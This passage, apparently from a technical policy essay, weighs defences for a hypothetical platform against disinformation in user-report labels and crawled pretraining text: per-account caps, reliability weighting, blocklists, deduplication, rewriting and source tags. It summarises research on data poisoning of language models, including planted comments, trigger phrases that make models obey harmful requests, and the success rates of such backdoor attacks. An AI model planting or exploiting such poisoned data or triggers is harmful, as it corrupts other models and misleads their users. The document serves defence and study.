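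The good results of AI writers do not settle the question either, because researchers mostly measure them with the same ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human-written ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and found that raters of all political leanings preferred its notes to human ones on average. Neither result measures accuracy. A 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, gives some reason to think that helpful notes are usually accurate, since 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But that study predates the AI writers, and good sources on vaccines are easy to find.

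R Street Institute also worries that a few operators could introduce a consistent bias, because only 24 AI accounts were writing notes in the period it studied. It found no sign that this had happened.

People can also influence an AI-written note without any model training. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and written suggestions. De and colleagues found that 48.8% of the suggestions could not be independently verified because they contained neither a link nor a checkable claim. Many of these were opinions about whether the post needed a note at all, and Grok adopted verifiable suggestions more often, which makes the figure less worrying. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a moral judgement.

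More troublingly, De and colleagues also found that among 285 revisions that included somebody's suggestion, notes' ratings improved no more when the suggestion was verifiable than when it wasn't. Raters apparently didn't reward verifiable suggestions, so training a system only on their ratings would do little to make it favor them. The number of revisions is small, though, and the ratings again measured helpfulness, so the result doesn't show that false suggestions got into the notes.

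### Limiting each account

The simplest way to protect a dataset is to limit how much any one person can add to it, as Bursztein recommends for spam reports. Suppose Fernpost draws its 30,000 report-based labels from a larger pool of reports, several of which may concern the same post. In this invented example, honest users send 90,000 reports and 200 coordinated accounts send 50 each, so 10% of the 100,000 reports are false. If Fernpost counts only five reports per account, the coordinated accounts contribute 1,000 of 91,000 reports, or about 1.1%.

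That calculation assumes that no honest user sends more than five reports, which is unlikely. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of raters on Community Notes give 80% of the ratings. If Fernpost's 90,000 honest reports follow the same pattern and come from 20,000 people, 4,000 of them send 18 reports each and the other 16,000 send one or two. The cap would then discard 52,000 of the 90,000 honest reports, and the false share would be about 2.6% instead of 1.1%.

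Attackers can also get round the cap by using more accounts. With 2,000 accounts sending five reports each, they can again submit 10,000 false reports, and the cap removes none of them. It still removes the 52,000 honest ones, so the false share rises to about 21%, twice what it would be with no cap. Selvam and colleagues estimate that maintaining a phone-verified account costs $3 a month. The 1,800 extra accounts would therefore cost about $5,400 a month, which would deter a casual attacker but probably not a government.

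| Invented case | Honest reports counted | False reports counted | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 accounts, no cap | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 200 accounts, cap of five, no heavy honest reporters | 90,000 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 200 accounts, cap of five, heavy honest reporters | 38,000 | 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 2,000 accounts, cap of five, heavy honest reporters | 38,000 | 10,000 | 21% |

Bursztein suggests a gentler alternative, in which each additional report from the same account counts for less. If the second counts for half, the third for a third and so on, an account that sends 50 reports has a total weight of about 4.5, and one that sends 18 has about 3.5. With the original 200 accounts, the false share is about 2.8%, much the same as with the cap. Fernpost keeps every honest report, which helps if a heavy reporter is the only person to notice a particular post. But as with the cap, manipulators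 can get around the weighting by splitting their reports among more accounts.

When Nudo and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes, or 3%, lost their helpful status. The most active raters were also more politically polarised than other raters and repeatedly rated the same authors, which is one reason the researchers suggest capping them or giving their ratings less weight. But the simulation doesn't show whether the 4,587 notes were accurate. How much a platform loses by limiting its most active raters depends on who they are, and some may be its most conscientious volunteers.

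A cap on each account does little to protect a narrow topic. The original 200 accounts can still send 1,000 reports under the cap. If they aim them all at 100 accurate posts about the referendum, each post gets ten, which may well be more than honest users would send. Fernpost therefore also needs to look for groups of accounts that report the same posts at about the same time, and to limit how much each group can contribute on any one topic. Such groups are hard to tell apart from honest users, who also report together, for instance when a popular account tells its followers about a false post.

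X's method of asking for ratings would help limit manipulation. If Fernpost picks both the posts and the people at random, an attacker with 1% of the accounts gets about 1% of the answers, however eager those accounts are to respond. But this is slower than using the reports people already send, many users won't reply, and those who do may know nothing about the claim.

### Weighting by track record

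Fernpost can give more weight to people who have been right before, instead of treating all accounts alike. If reporters judge independently, and each is right with probability *p* on true and false posts alike, the best weight for a report is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This gives a weight of about 2.2 to someone who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 to someone who is right 60% of the time, and zero to someone who is right half the time. One reporter with 90% accuracy therefore counts for more than five with 60% accuracy. This restores the influence of honest heavy reporters, but it fails if the reporters are not independent. For example, if one person runs six accounts, the method can count that person's opinion six times.

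Filtering out unreliable raters can fail when those raters help decide the verdicts they are judged against. Community Notes filters out raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the final verdicts. In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, this worked well while bad raters were a small minority. It broke down when they reached about 12%, even though they were acting separately, because they were shifting the final verdicts. Every note published in that scenario was unhelpful.

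Fernpost can avoid this by comparing reporters with its own trained reviewers instead of with each other. A patient attacker can still build a good record on easy cases, such as obvious scams, and then use it to lie about the referendum. Separate records for each topic make that harder, but few people have enough checked reports on one topic to earn a reliable score. New users have no record at all, including honest people who join because something is happening in their own town.

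### Checking a sample of the labels

A track record is reliable only if the reviewers' labels behind it are accurate, so reviewers need to spend some of their time checking. They should relabel a random sample of posts without seeing how users reported them. If they disagree with 40 of 400 labels, about 10% of the report-based labels are wrong, give or take three percentage points. Liu and colleagues describe expert reviewers at Meta who produce a few hundred labels a week. At that rate, Fernpost would need a week or two to check 400 labels.

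A random sample can easily miss a concentrated attack. If 100 of the 30,000 report-based labels are false and all of them concern the referendum, a sample of 400 will contain one or two of them on average, and none about a quarter of the time. Fernpost should therefore also sample labels from its most sensitive topics. If it has 200 labels on the referendum and half are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain about 25 errors, enough to justify dropping user reports as a source of labels on that topic until reviewers have checked the rest.

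Reviewers can all make the same mistake, particularly if they rely on the same bad source or judge a post by the outlet it links to rather than by what it claims. Having two people check each post separately catches careless mistakes but is less effective at catching errors that both make.

### Keeping reports apart from penalties

Bursztein also advises against letting reports lead directly to penalties. Suppose Fernpost automatically removes any post that gets ten reports and then trains its classifier on the removed posts. Ten false reports would take down an accurate post and add it to the training data as an example of a false claim. After the next round of training, the classifier could remove similar posts that nobody had reported. A safer system would only send reported posts to a reviewer and use the reviewer's decision as the label.

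This means false posts stay up longer while they wait for review. Organised users can still fill the queue with their opponents' posts, leaving reviewers less time for everything else. Fernpost can reserve part of the reviewers' day for posts chosen at random, since no campaign can control that selection. It should also be slow to punish whoever seems to gain from manipulation. Bursztein says Google saw countless cases in which attackers artificially boosted legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get innocent users penalised.

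## Filtering disinformation out of training text

Both of Fernpost's tools also learn from a billion crawled pages, and protecting labels does not remove disinformation from those pages. Developers of open corpora discard most of what crawlers collect. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Simple rules removed about 85% of them, and three-quarters of the rest were duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. None of these steps checks whether a document is true, but some remove disinformation by accident. A team can adapt them or add others to target it.

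### Blocking known sources

A blocklist is a list of web addresses whose pages the pipeline discards. Applying it takes little computation because software doesn't have to analyze the page's text, and it removes everything from a listed site, including claims that no fact-checker has examined. It suits a network like Pravda, whose domains CheckFirst already tracks.

Most developers use blocklists compiled for purposes other than catching disinformation, so a propaganda site would usually get through. Dolma 3 takes its banned words and addresses from two earlier corpora, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, mainly to remove spam and adult content, and they account for only 0.9% of the documents. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of about 4.6 million addresses, originally meant for universities, of which about 4.5 million are adult sites.

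ELMOD, a small German and English model from the Fraunhofer research institute, is an exception. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) include "fake news" among the categories they block using a public blocklist called UT1. But the list may not remove much. *FLUX* (2026) reports that UT1 removed 12,057 documents from part of a 2025 crawl, while the language filter removed 156 million.

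Even a complete blocklist of propaganda outlets would miss most copies of their material. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state-coordinated media were on known government or news domains. Blocking all of those domains would leave about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million matched documents in the corpus and would also remove any accurate reporting on the blocked sites.

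Wrongly blocking a large site removes many legitimate pages. When the RefinedWeb team tested its blocklist on 832 million pages, the list matched about 6 million. Fewer than 100 wrongly listed domains, including blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites, made up a significant part of those matches. The team found them by reviewing every address with more than 4,000 matches, a sensible check for a disinformation blocklist too.

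### Separating comments from articles

Blocklists don't help against comments planted on reputable sites, which should be dealt with during text extraction. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software should treat comments separately, either dropping them or filtering them more strictly than the article. In their count, WordPress appears on 85% of the pages with comments, so software that recognised its comment format would cover most of them.

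Dolma 3 extracts text from web pages with a program called Resiliparse, which let through nearly three-quarters of the planted comments in the simulation by Graf and colleagues. FineWeb and *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish model, use another program, Trafilatura, which has a setting that leaves comments out. Far fewer planted comments might get through with that setting on, but the simulation didn't test it.

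Dropping every comment would also lose useful text, such as technical advice or a reader's correction under a false article. Separate filters for articles and comments would keep more of this text and let a team delete a planted comment without deleting the honest article above it, which a filter that keeps or drops whole pages can't do.

Graf and colleagues also propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. That would be easier than judging each comment, but it would penalise small blogs whose owners moderate them carefully.

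### Removing duplicates

Dolma 3 removes duplicates in three steps. The first removes identical documents, which were 67% of what remained after the earlier rules. The second removes near-identical ones, such as the same article under a different header, and the third removes passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across the corpus. If a propaganda network publishes the same article on 40 sites, the corpus should end up with one copy. Deduplication is probably the most useful step an ordinary pipeline takes against disinformation, since repetition makes a model more likely to learn a claim.

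Deduplication leaves translations and reworded versions in the corpus, and a language model can produce both easily. Removing duplicates can even help a disinformation campaign. If 50 newspapers print the same agency report that a referendum will go ahead, only one copy stays in the corpus, but 50 differently worded articles saying the opposite all stay.

How widely the developer looks for copies also matters. Gold and colleagues remove duplicates within each crawl, so an article that appears in ten crawls could survive ten times. The *MoganBert-TR* pipeline also compares each month's text with everything it has already kept. DFRLab thinks Llama could recite RT's article on Ukrainian laboratories because Common Crawl had captured it so often, which is a good reason to remove duplicates across crawls too.

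### Scoring quality

A quality classifier scores each document, and the developer keeps those with high scores. The Dolma 3 team trained its classifier to tell question-and-answer text and chatbot conversations from ordinary web pages, so a high score means a page resembles a helpful answer. Gold and colleagues adapted an approach from FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational value. A language model rated 1.4 million documents from 0 to 5, and a simpler model learned to predict the ratings for the rest. Test models trained on text that scored 2 or more did better on benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, but those benchmarks don't measure whether a model has learned political falsehoods.

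Such filters probably catch clumsy spam and badly translated propaganda, but they pass anything fluent. In one simulation, Graf and colleagues added to a page a comment saying that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page scored about 300 times the threshold for its topic, though the rest of its text may explain most of that score. Dolma 3 also repeats some of its highest-scoring documents, so a polished propaganda article could appear more often in training than an honest but badly written local report.

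Dolma 3 does have one step that would help an auditor. It sorts documents into 24 topics, including politics, so a team could run slower and more expensive checks on just the political documents.

### Matching known false claims

In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing training text with what fact-checkers have published. For example, text about sub-Saharan Africa could be checked against the work of Africa Check. They add that developers who rely on such organisations should consider helping to fund them. Neither Dolma 3 nor ELMOD includes a step like this.

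Software would first have to pick out the claims in a document and look for similar ones in a database, then judge whether the document asserts the claim, denies it or only reports that somebody made it. The last step is the difficult one because an article debunking the biolabs story also repeats it. A filter that looked only for similar wording would delete the debunk along with the original.

Checking training text against fact-checked claims, if done well, would find false claims that blocklists and duplicate removal miss because they appear on unlisted sites or in new words. It would still miss claims that fact-checkers haven't reached and slanted text that makes no false claim. To find state-coordinated text, a team could compare the corpus with the 118 million state media articles from 136 countries that Li and colleagues have assembled. They say their collection is larger and covers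 more languages than earlier propaganda datasets. Because it includes the BBC, a match would be a reason to review a page, but not to delete it.

### Comparing snapshots of a page

Common Crawl keeps its old captures, so a developer can compare a page with its earlier versions. Graf and colleagues suggest treating a page as riskier if new comments have appeared between crawls. The comparison would reveal, for example, a comment about a referendum added to a 2019 travel article the week before the vote. The developer could then hold back new comments until they had lasted through several crawls, giving the site's moderators time to delete them.

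This is only a proposal so far, and it can't catch a comment that was there at the first capture or a propaganda site that has been consistent from the start. Delaying all new text would also keep out honest reports of recent events, which are already scarce.

When two documents are nearly identical, Dolma 3 keeps the more recent one. If the only difference is an added comment, the version with the comment survives. Keeping the older version would leave out the comment, but it would also discard corrections that newspapers make to their own articles. In either case, the versions have to be compared before deduplication deletes one.

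### When most of what a filter removes is clean

Suppose a filter catches 95% of propaganda and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. If 1.64% of a million documents are propaganda (the match rate in Chinese CulturaX), the filter removes 15,580 propaganda documents and misses 820. It also removes 9,836 of the 983,600 clean documents, so its precision is 61%. If only 0.01% of the documents are propaganda, the same filter removes 95 propaganda documents and 9,999 clean ones, and its precision is under 1%.

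In general,

precision = *r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*))

where *r* is recall, *s* is the share of documents that are bad, and *f* is the share of clean documents that the filter wrongly flags. To reach 90% precision when 0.01% of documents are bad, the filter could flag only about one clean document in 95,000.

A filter with low precision won't make its mistakes at random. If it targets propaganda about a referendum, it is most likely to wrongly remove fact-checks and honest reports about the same referendum, which would have taught the model the truth. Losing documents may not matter much in itself, because Dolma 3's pipeline already discards most of them, and losing another 1% at random would hardly hurt.

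A team can improve precision by running the filter only where it expects to find disinformation. The last two rows of the table use Fernpost's invented figures for the referendum and the regional vote in a small language, each with 4,000 planted pages.

| Documents filtered | Share that are bad | Bad removed | Clean removed | Bad left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1.64% | 15,580 | 9,836 | 820 | 61% |
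| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 5 | 0.9% |
| 40,000 on the referendum | 10% | 3,800 | 360 | 200 | 91% |
| 4,400 on the regional vote | 91% | 3,800 | 4 | 200 | 99.9% |

Precision is almost perfect for the regional vote, but the 200 planted pages that remain are still a third of the training text about it. The result would probably be worse in practice, because a filter is likely to have lower recall in a language with few examples to train it on. The 95% recall is also optimistic for new campaigns in any language, since a team can only measure recall on propaganda it already knows about.

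### Rewriting the text

Some developers use a language model to rewrite training text they would otherwise discard. Gold and colleagues did this with 84 billion tokens of German text that had just missed their quality cutoff, rewriting it in the style of textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. Test models trained on the rewritten text did about as well as those trained on higher-quality original text.

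Graf and colleagues tested whether rewriting also removes planted text. They split pages into passages of up to 225 words and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, trigger phrases attached to harmful questions in 6.7%, and claims that one company was better than another in 65.3%. Because a good paraphrase preserves what the text says, the loss of about a third of the claims is perhaps more surprising than the survival of the rest.

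Rewriting training text could make the disinformation problem worse. A crude falsehood from a comment section may come out reading like an encyclopedia entry, and a search for matching word sequences would no longer find it. A team that rewrites its text should therefore search for matches before rewriting.

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) compared four ways of rewriting fine-tuning data. They tested attacks that make a model obey harmful requests after a trigger, and one that makes it more likely to obey them in general. The table gives the attacks' average success across four models.

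| Instructions to the rewriting model | Attacks with a trigger | Attack without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Paraphrase with security instructions | 42.9% | 44.4% |
| Rewrite with a general safety instruction | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| The same, with similar harmless examples to follow | 30.7% | 31.1% |

Plain paraphrasing works fairly well against triggers, presumably because it often changes the trigger phrase. When there is no trigger, it does little, and it didn't help at all on two of the four models. This fits what Graf and colleagues found. The harmless examples made the biggest difference. In one timing test, adding them and rewriting the text lengthened the whole process by 38.5%.

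None of this shows that rewriting can remove false claims. A language model can usually recognise a harmful request from the text alone, but to check and correct a claim that a minister cancelled a referendum, it would need reliable pages about the referendum. The team would have to find those pages first, and a bad page among them could introduce a falsehood into text that had been accurate.

### Who decides what counts as disinformation

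Someone has to choose which sites to block and which claims to treat as false. Fabrice Prigent has chosen some of the sites through the UT1 list. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), Prigent updated the list two or three times a week, with additions from both people and software. The list is useful for its usual purpose, controlling internet access in schools, but the process behind it was not designed to decide what AI models learn about politics.

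Many claims are also in genuine dispute. Waight and colleagues avoid the word "propaganda" because people sometimes use it to attack media they oppose. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which tests whether language models can tell good sources from bad, concedes that trustworthiness is "subjective and context-dependent" but treats some sources as objectively untrustworthy. Both positions seem reasonable, because there is little to dispute about a site that impersonates a newspaper but more about a partisan outlet that gets some stories right.

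Other claims seem settled but later come into doubt. In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that said COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, citing new investigations into the origin of the virus. Facebook could change its rule in a day, but a model trained in April on text filtered by that rule would not have changed until its developer retrained it.

Filters are also likely to work unevenly across languages. They may remove a false story in English but leave it in the corpus in a language where no fact-checker has examined it. Independent fact-checkers may be unable to work in countries where the government restricts the press, so fact-checks will often be missing where state-coordinated text is most common.

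Ratings of news sites can also be politically biased, since customers' preferences may influence the company that sells them and its staff have political views. If the company wrongly gives low ratings mostly to sites on one side, the filtered training data will contain less text from that side. DFRLab wants audits of important public archives such as Common Crawl so that developers can filter out harmful material before training. That would help small teams that can't check the data themselves, but one wrong decision in a shared filter could affect many models at once.

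These are good reasons for care, but leaving the text unfiltered isn't neutral either. Governments have already shaped what is on the web, and quality classifiers already exclude most pages for reasons unrelated to truth. Ferentinos and colleagues accept that there can be valid arguments for leaving material in, and urge particular caution with political topics. They want developers to have a thorough process for deciding what to filter.

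As part of that process, the developer could publish its criteria. Criteria about conduct are easier to defend than verdicts on contested claims. An outsider can check whether a site copies the design of a newspaper it has no connection with, whatever they think of the site's politics. However, people running a disinformation campaign can also read the criteria and adjust. Site owners should also be able to appeal, which they can only do if the developer tells them they are on the list. A successful appeal only affects models trained afterwards.

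Ferentinos and colleagues also suggest lowering a source's weight instead of deleting it. In the invented referendum example, Fernpost could count each flagged page as a tenth of a page. The planted pages would fall from 10% of the referendum text to 1.6%, compared with 0.6% if the team deleted everything it flagged, but the 360 honest pages flagged by mistake would keep some influence. Lower weights also suit state-coordinated articles that are slanted but accurate, because the assistant should still be able to report what a government says about itself.

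## Keeping examples of disinformation for tools that must recognise it

Fernpost's classifier and assistant share a base model, so anything the filters delete from its training data is lost to both. Deletion makes sense for the assistant, because the eight models tested in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) chose the false answer at least 95.8% of the time when asked directly after training on false content. But a classifier built on a model that was never trained on a campaign's stories may fail to recognise them in users' posts.

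A classifier that detects disinformation needs labelled examples of it for fine-tuning. It is less clear whether its base model must also be pretrained on unlabelled disinformation. Most of the evidence comes from the related problem of toxic text, meaning insults, threats and obscenity.

### Toxic text and the ability to detect it

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of two public corpora. To measure detection, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text. Their strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. The model trained on the rest produced 52.1% less toxic text than one trained on all of C4, but was 5.2% worse at identifying toxicity.

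That average combines very different results. On one standard test set, the detection score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. On the hardest set, a late round of examples from an adversarial dataset, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Labelled examples in fine-tuning therefore didn't fully replace what the filter had removed. The loss was largest on difficult cases, which are probably closest to what a determined campaign would post.

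The smaller corpus does not explain the loss well. A quality filter improved detection by 1.8% even though it removed more than half of C4. Removing the least toxic 8% of documents also improved detection, by 1.4%, but increased toxic output by 15.6%.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided the problem of corpus size by adding toxic text instead of removing it. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus 4chan posts, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. Detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan posts rose.

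The models' raw output became more toxic, as expected, but also easier to correct. On one set of prompts, the model with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity, compared with 41.4 for the clean model. The researchers then steered both models by shifting their internal activations away from toxicity as they generated text. With weak steering, the 4chan model scored 16.3 and the clean model 36.3. Li and colleagues think a model has to represent toxicity distinctly before anyone can suppress it without damaging everything else. The advantage was much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers (37.6 against 39.3), and it shrank again when 4chan text exceeded 10%.

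### Partisan text and misinformation detectors

Applying these results directly to disinformation would be risky. Insults tend to be recognisable from their wording, so a model that has read many of them has learned something about spotting new ones. But a false report of a secret treaty can use the same words as a true one, and a model that reads it often enough without a label marking it as false may learn the claim as fact.

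Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They made four versions of RoBERTa, an older language model often used for classification, by continuing its pretraining on news or Reddit posts from the American left or right. They then fine-tuned the original and all four versions on the same labelled political claims. The original did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false claims) of 88.8%. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 88.6%, and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored lowest, at 86.0%.

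The versions trained on left-leaning text were also more likely to flag misinformation from right-leaning media and less likely to flag it from left-leaning media, while the right-leaning versions did the reverse. In the paper's examples, both right-leaning versions failed to flag a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime, and both left-leaning versions failed to flag a false comparison of water bills by Bernie Sanders. Combining models with different leanings raised balanced accuracy to 90.9%.

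The partisan text came from established media and ordinary Reddit users, so it was not disinformation, and RoBERTa is far smaller than current models. Still, the result suggests that leaving a campaign's text unlabelled in the corpus could make a classifier less likely to flag that campaign's material. If so, the two tools' requirements conflict less than the toxicity experiments imply, because unlabelled propaganda would be bad for both. No published experiment seems to have filtered disinformation out of a pretraining corpus and then measured how well a current model detects it.

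### A separate store for the classifier

Fernpost can move deleted pages into a store used only for the classifier. Reviewers check a sample and label it. During fine-tuning, the classifier takes the text as input and learns to output the label, so training doesn't reward it for producing the false claim.

A developer can train an assistant in a similar way. *Beyond Belief* (2026) describes fine-tuning in which a model reads one of 249 generated misinformation messages and decides whether to act on it, for example by sending a payment. The training applies only to the model's reply, which always declines in a fixed sentence and takes no action. A model trained only on such examples might learn to decline everything. But fine-tuning on genuine requests alone made the model more likely to act than before, so the balance between the two kinds of example matters.

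Slocum and colleagues found some support for leaving the user's words out of training. A model trained on conversations that supported a falsehood adopted it less fully when the training covered only the assistant's turns. The model still learned from those turns, because the assistant asserted the falsehood in them.

If filtering the corpus makes the classifier worse, Fernpost can copy the base model, continue pretraining the copy on material from the store, and use that copy only for the classifier. This costs much less than pretraining two models from scratch. To counter the leniency that Feng and colleagues found, the extra text should include fact-checks and independent reports on the same subjects. Fernpost should also keep the store off the open web, or crawlers may collect it and return the deleted pages to the next corpus.

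### Source tags

Fernpost could instead leave doubtful text in the shared corpus and put a source tag in front of it. The model then learns to predict the text given the tag, and may learn to keep one source's claims separate from another's.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested the simplest kind of tag, putting each page's web address before its text. Models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters improved consistently. The researchers also tried scrambled addresses and concluded that the tags help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Such tags don't mark which groups are trustworthy.

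A model can learn from its training data, to a limited extent, which sources are reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements about who each alias stood for. Every statement carried one of two meaningless tags. Questions and answers elsewhere in the data always agreed with statements under the first tag and always contradicted those under the second. The model then trained on new tagged statements, with no questions to confirm or contradict them, and it absorbed more from those under the first tag.

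The difference was small, though it persisted over 20 repetitions. The model also learned some of the contradicted statements, and the difference narrowed when the tags predicted accuracy less well. In one test, the model learned more from a tag it had never seen than from the reliable one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain.

Tags are therefore least useful in the cases where Fernpost most needs them. An outlet that mixes accurate reports with invented ones gives the model a weak signal. The training data must also contradict the outlet often enough for the model to learn that it is unreliable, which may never happen for a site covering a regional vote in a small language.

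Tags can also describe the content of a text. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) marked training text with either a toxicity score or a sentence labelling it toxic or non-toxic. The sentences worked better, and training on text marked with them both reduced the probability of toxic output by up to 61% and improved the detection of bias by 1.3%.

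When Li and colleagues tested the two methods for comparison with their own, toxicity roughly halved on one set of prompts, from 41.4 to 22.0 with scores and 19.0 with sentences. On another set it fell only slightly, from 31.2 to 28.3 with scores and 30.1 with sentences. A larger obstacle for Fernpost is that to mark a billion pages as true or false, software would first have to check their claims, whereas it can score toxicity from the text alone.

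### Warnings that a document is false

A developer who knows that a claim is false could leave it in the corpus with a warning. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes a similar approach, training models on false claims that are explicitly labelled as false and paired with corrections. It compares this to vaccination, in which controlled exposure builds resistance.

The experiments on warnings are discouraging. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents supporting a false claim. Each document began with a warning that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version of the warning also identified the false parts. Both versions weakened the model's acceptance of absurd claims, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on plausible ones, such as a false account of a recent event.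 A more conspicuous warning, which said the document came from "Makebelievistan", did no better.

The model could interpret the warnings. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it readily identified them as false. During training, it either didn't use that ability or learned the claims anyway.

The researchers did succeed when they turned the documents into conversations that each opened with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. The same instruction at the top of an ordinary document was less effective. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role, without changing its normal answers. Converting crawled pages this way would be a lot of work, and deleting them would be easier.

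Each model in this experiment was trained on tens of thousands of documents promoting one claim, so a few pages with warnings might do less harm in a large corpus. Fact-checks also differ from these documents because they argue against the claim throughout. The result is a reason not to rely on a warning above a propaganda article, but it doesn't justify deleting an article that debunks one.

### Labelling by source or by claim

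The store is only useful if its labels are right. The easy way to label it is by source, giving every article from an unreliable outlet the label "false claim". In *Fake News Detection*, Raza, Paulen-Patterson and Ding (2024) compared part of a dataset labelled this way with 10,000 articles that GPT-4 labelled one by one and eight people then reviewed over four weeks. The full source-labelled dataset has nearly 1.8 million articles, with labels based on ratings of 361 outlets.

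RoBERTa's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.7% on the individually labelled articles and 83.6% on those labelled by source. Raza and colleagues conclude that the individual labels are more accurate, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because the two datasets contain different articles and the researchers tested each detector on the same kind of label they had trained it on. The 83.6% score measures how well the detector predicts an outlet's rating, which it could do without recognising any falsehoods.

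Detectors readily learn such shortcuts. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) examined a dataset for training software to recognise AI-written text. Nearly 95% of the examples from one model, Claude, began with "Here is" or a similar phrase. A detector trained on them relied heavily on those opening words, so people could more easily fool it by adding them to human-written text. A detector trained with source labels can similarly learn an outlet's stock phrases, favourite subjects or translation habits.

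Suppose Fernpost trains a detector on 10,000 articles, half of them from outlets rated unreliable. In this invented example, 2,000 of the unreliable outlets' articles contain a false claim, and so do 100 of the others. Labelling by source marks 3,000 accurate articles as false and 100 false ones as acceptable. If the detector learns to recognise the outlets perfectly, it will score 100% on a test labelled by source, but its precision will be 40% and its recall 95% when articles are labelled by whether they contain a false claim.

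Recall stays high only while the falsehoods appear on the expected sites. If a campaign gets another 1,000 false articles onto respectable sites, the detector misses all of them, and recall drops to 65%. Doppelganger's copies of real newspapers might evade the detector for the same reason, if the operators imitate the writing as well as the design.

Labelling by claim means checking what an article asserts, regardless of who published it. The training set should include accurate articles from bad outlets and false ones from good outlets, so that the outlet's style no longer predicts the label. Fernpost can test whether the detector still relies on the outlet by keeping every article from some outlets out of training. If recall is much lower on those outlets, the detector has probably learned to recognise publishers. Raza and colleagues also mention work that uses language models to rewrite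 articles in different styles, which makes detectors less sensitive to style.

Claim labels are slow to produce, and they help less with a story nobody has checked yet. Source ratings are still useful for deciding which articles to check first. They are also safer for filtering a corpus than for labelling examples, because deleting an accurate article loses one document, while labelling it "false claim" trains the classifier on an error.

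### What Fernpost does with each kind of material

Fernpost should probably start with one filtered corpus for both tools and a separate store of disinformation examples for the classifier. The strictest filter reduced toxicity detection by 5.2%. If the classifier's recall fell by the same percentage, which is only a guess, it would miss about 160 more of the day's 4,000 false posts. That would justify testing a classifier built on a further-pretrained copy, but not putting known falsehoods back into the assistant's training data.

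| Material | Shared pretraining corpus | Assistant's fine-tuning | Classifier's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles from sites that impersonate newspapers or mass-copy propaganda | Delete | Use a few as messages to answer, training only on the reply | Keep a checked sample, labelled by claim |
| False comments planted on honest pages | Delete the comment, keep the page | Leave out | Keep a checked sample, labelled "false claim" |
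| State-coordinated articles that are accurate but slanted | Down-weight and tag with the source | Add examples that attribute the view to the government | Keep some, labelled "acceptable" |
| Pages that match propaganda but that nobody has checked | Down-weight | Leave out | Leave out until a reviewer has checked them |
| False articles on respectable sites | Delete, or replace with the corrected version | Leave out | Keep, labelled "false claim" |
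| Fact-checks that quote a falsehood to refute it | Keep at full weight | Keep as models for answers | Keep, labelled "acceptable" |
| Claims still in genuine dispute | Keep, tagged with the source | Add examples that set out the dispute | Leave out |

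## Recording where data came from and whether it has changed

Fernpost can delete, tag or down-weight pages by source only if it knows where each page came from and what has happened to it since. A good provenance record can show who published a page, whether its text has changed since capture, and what Fernpost's software did to it, but not whether the page is true.

A team that mistakes a complete record for a sign of truth can end up trusting propaganda over an accurate report. In an invented example, a propaganda outlet publishes a digitally signed article falsely claiming that the government has cancelled the referendum, while a voter posts, truthfully but without a signature, that the polling station in her village has not opened. Fernpost can confirm that the outlet published the article and that nobody has altered it. For the voter's post, it can establish only which account it came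 from and when the crawler saved it.

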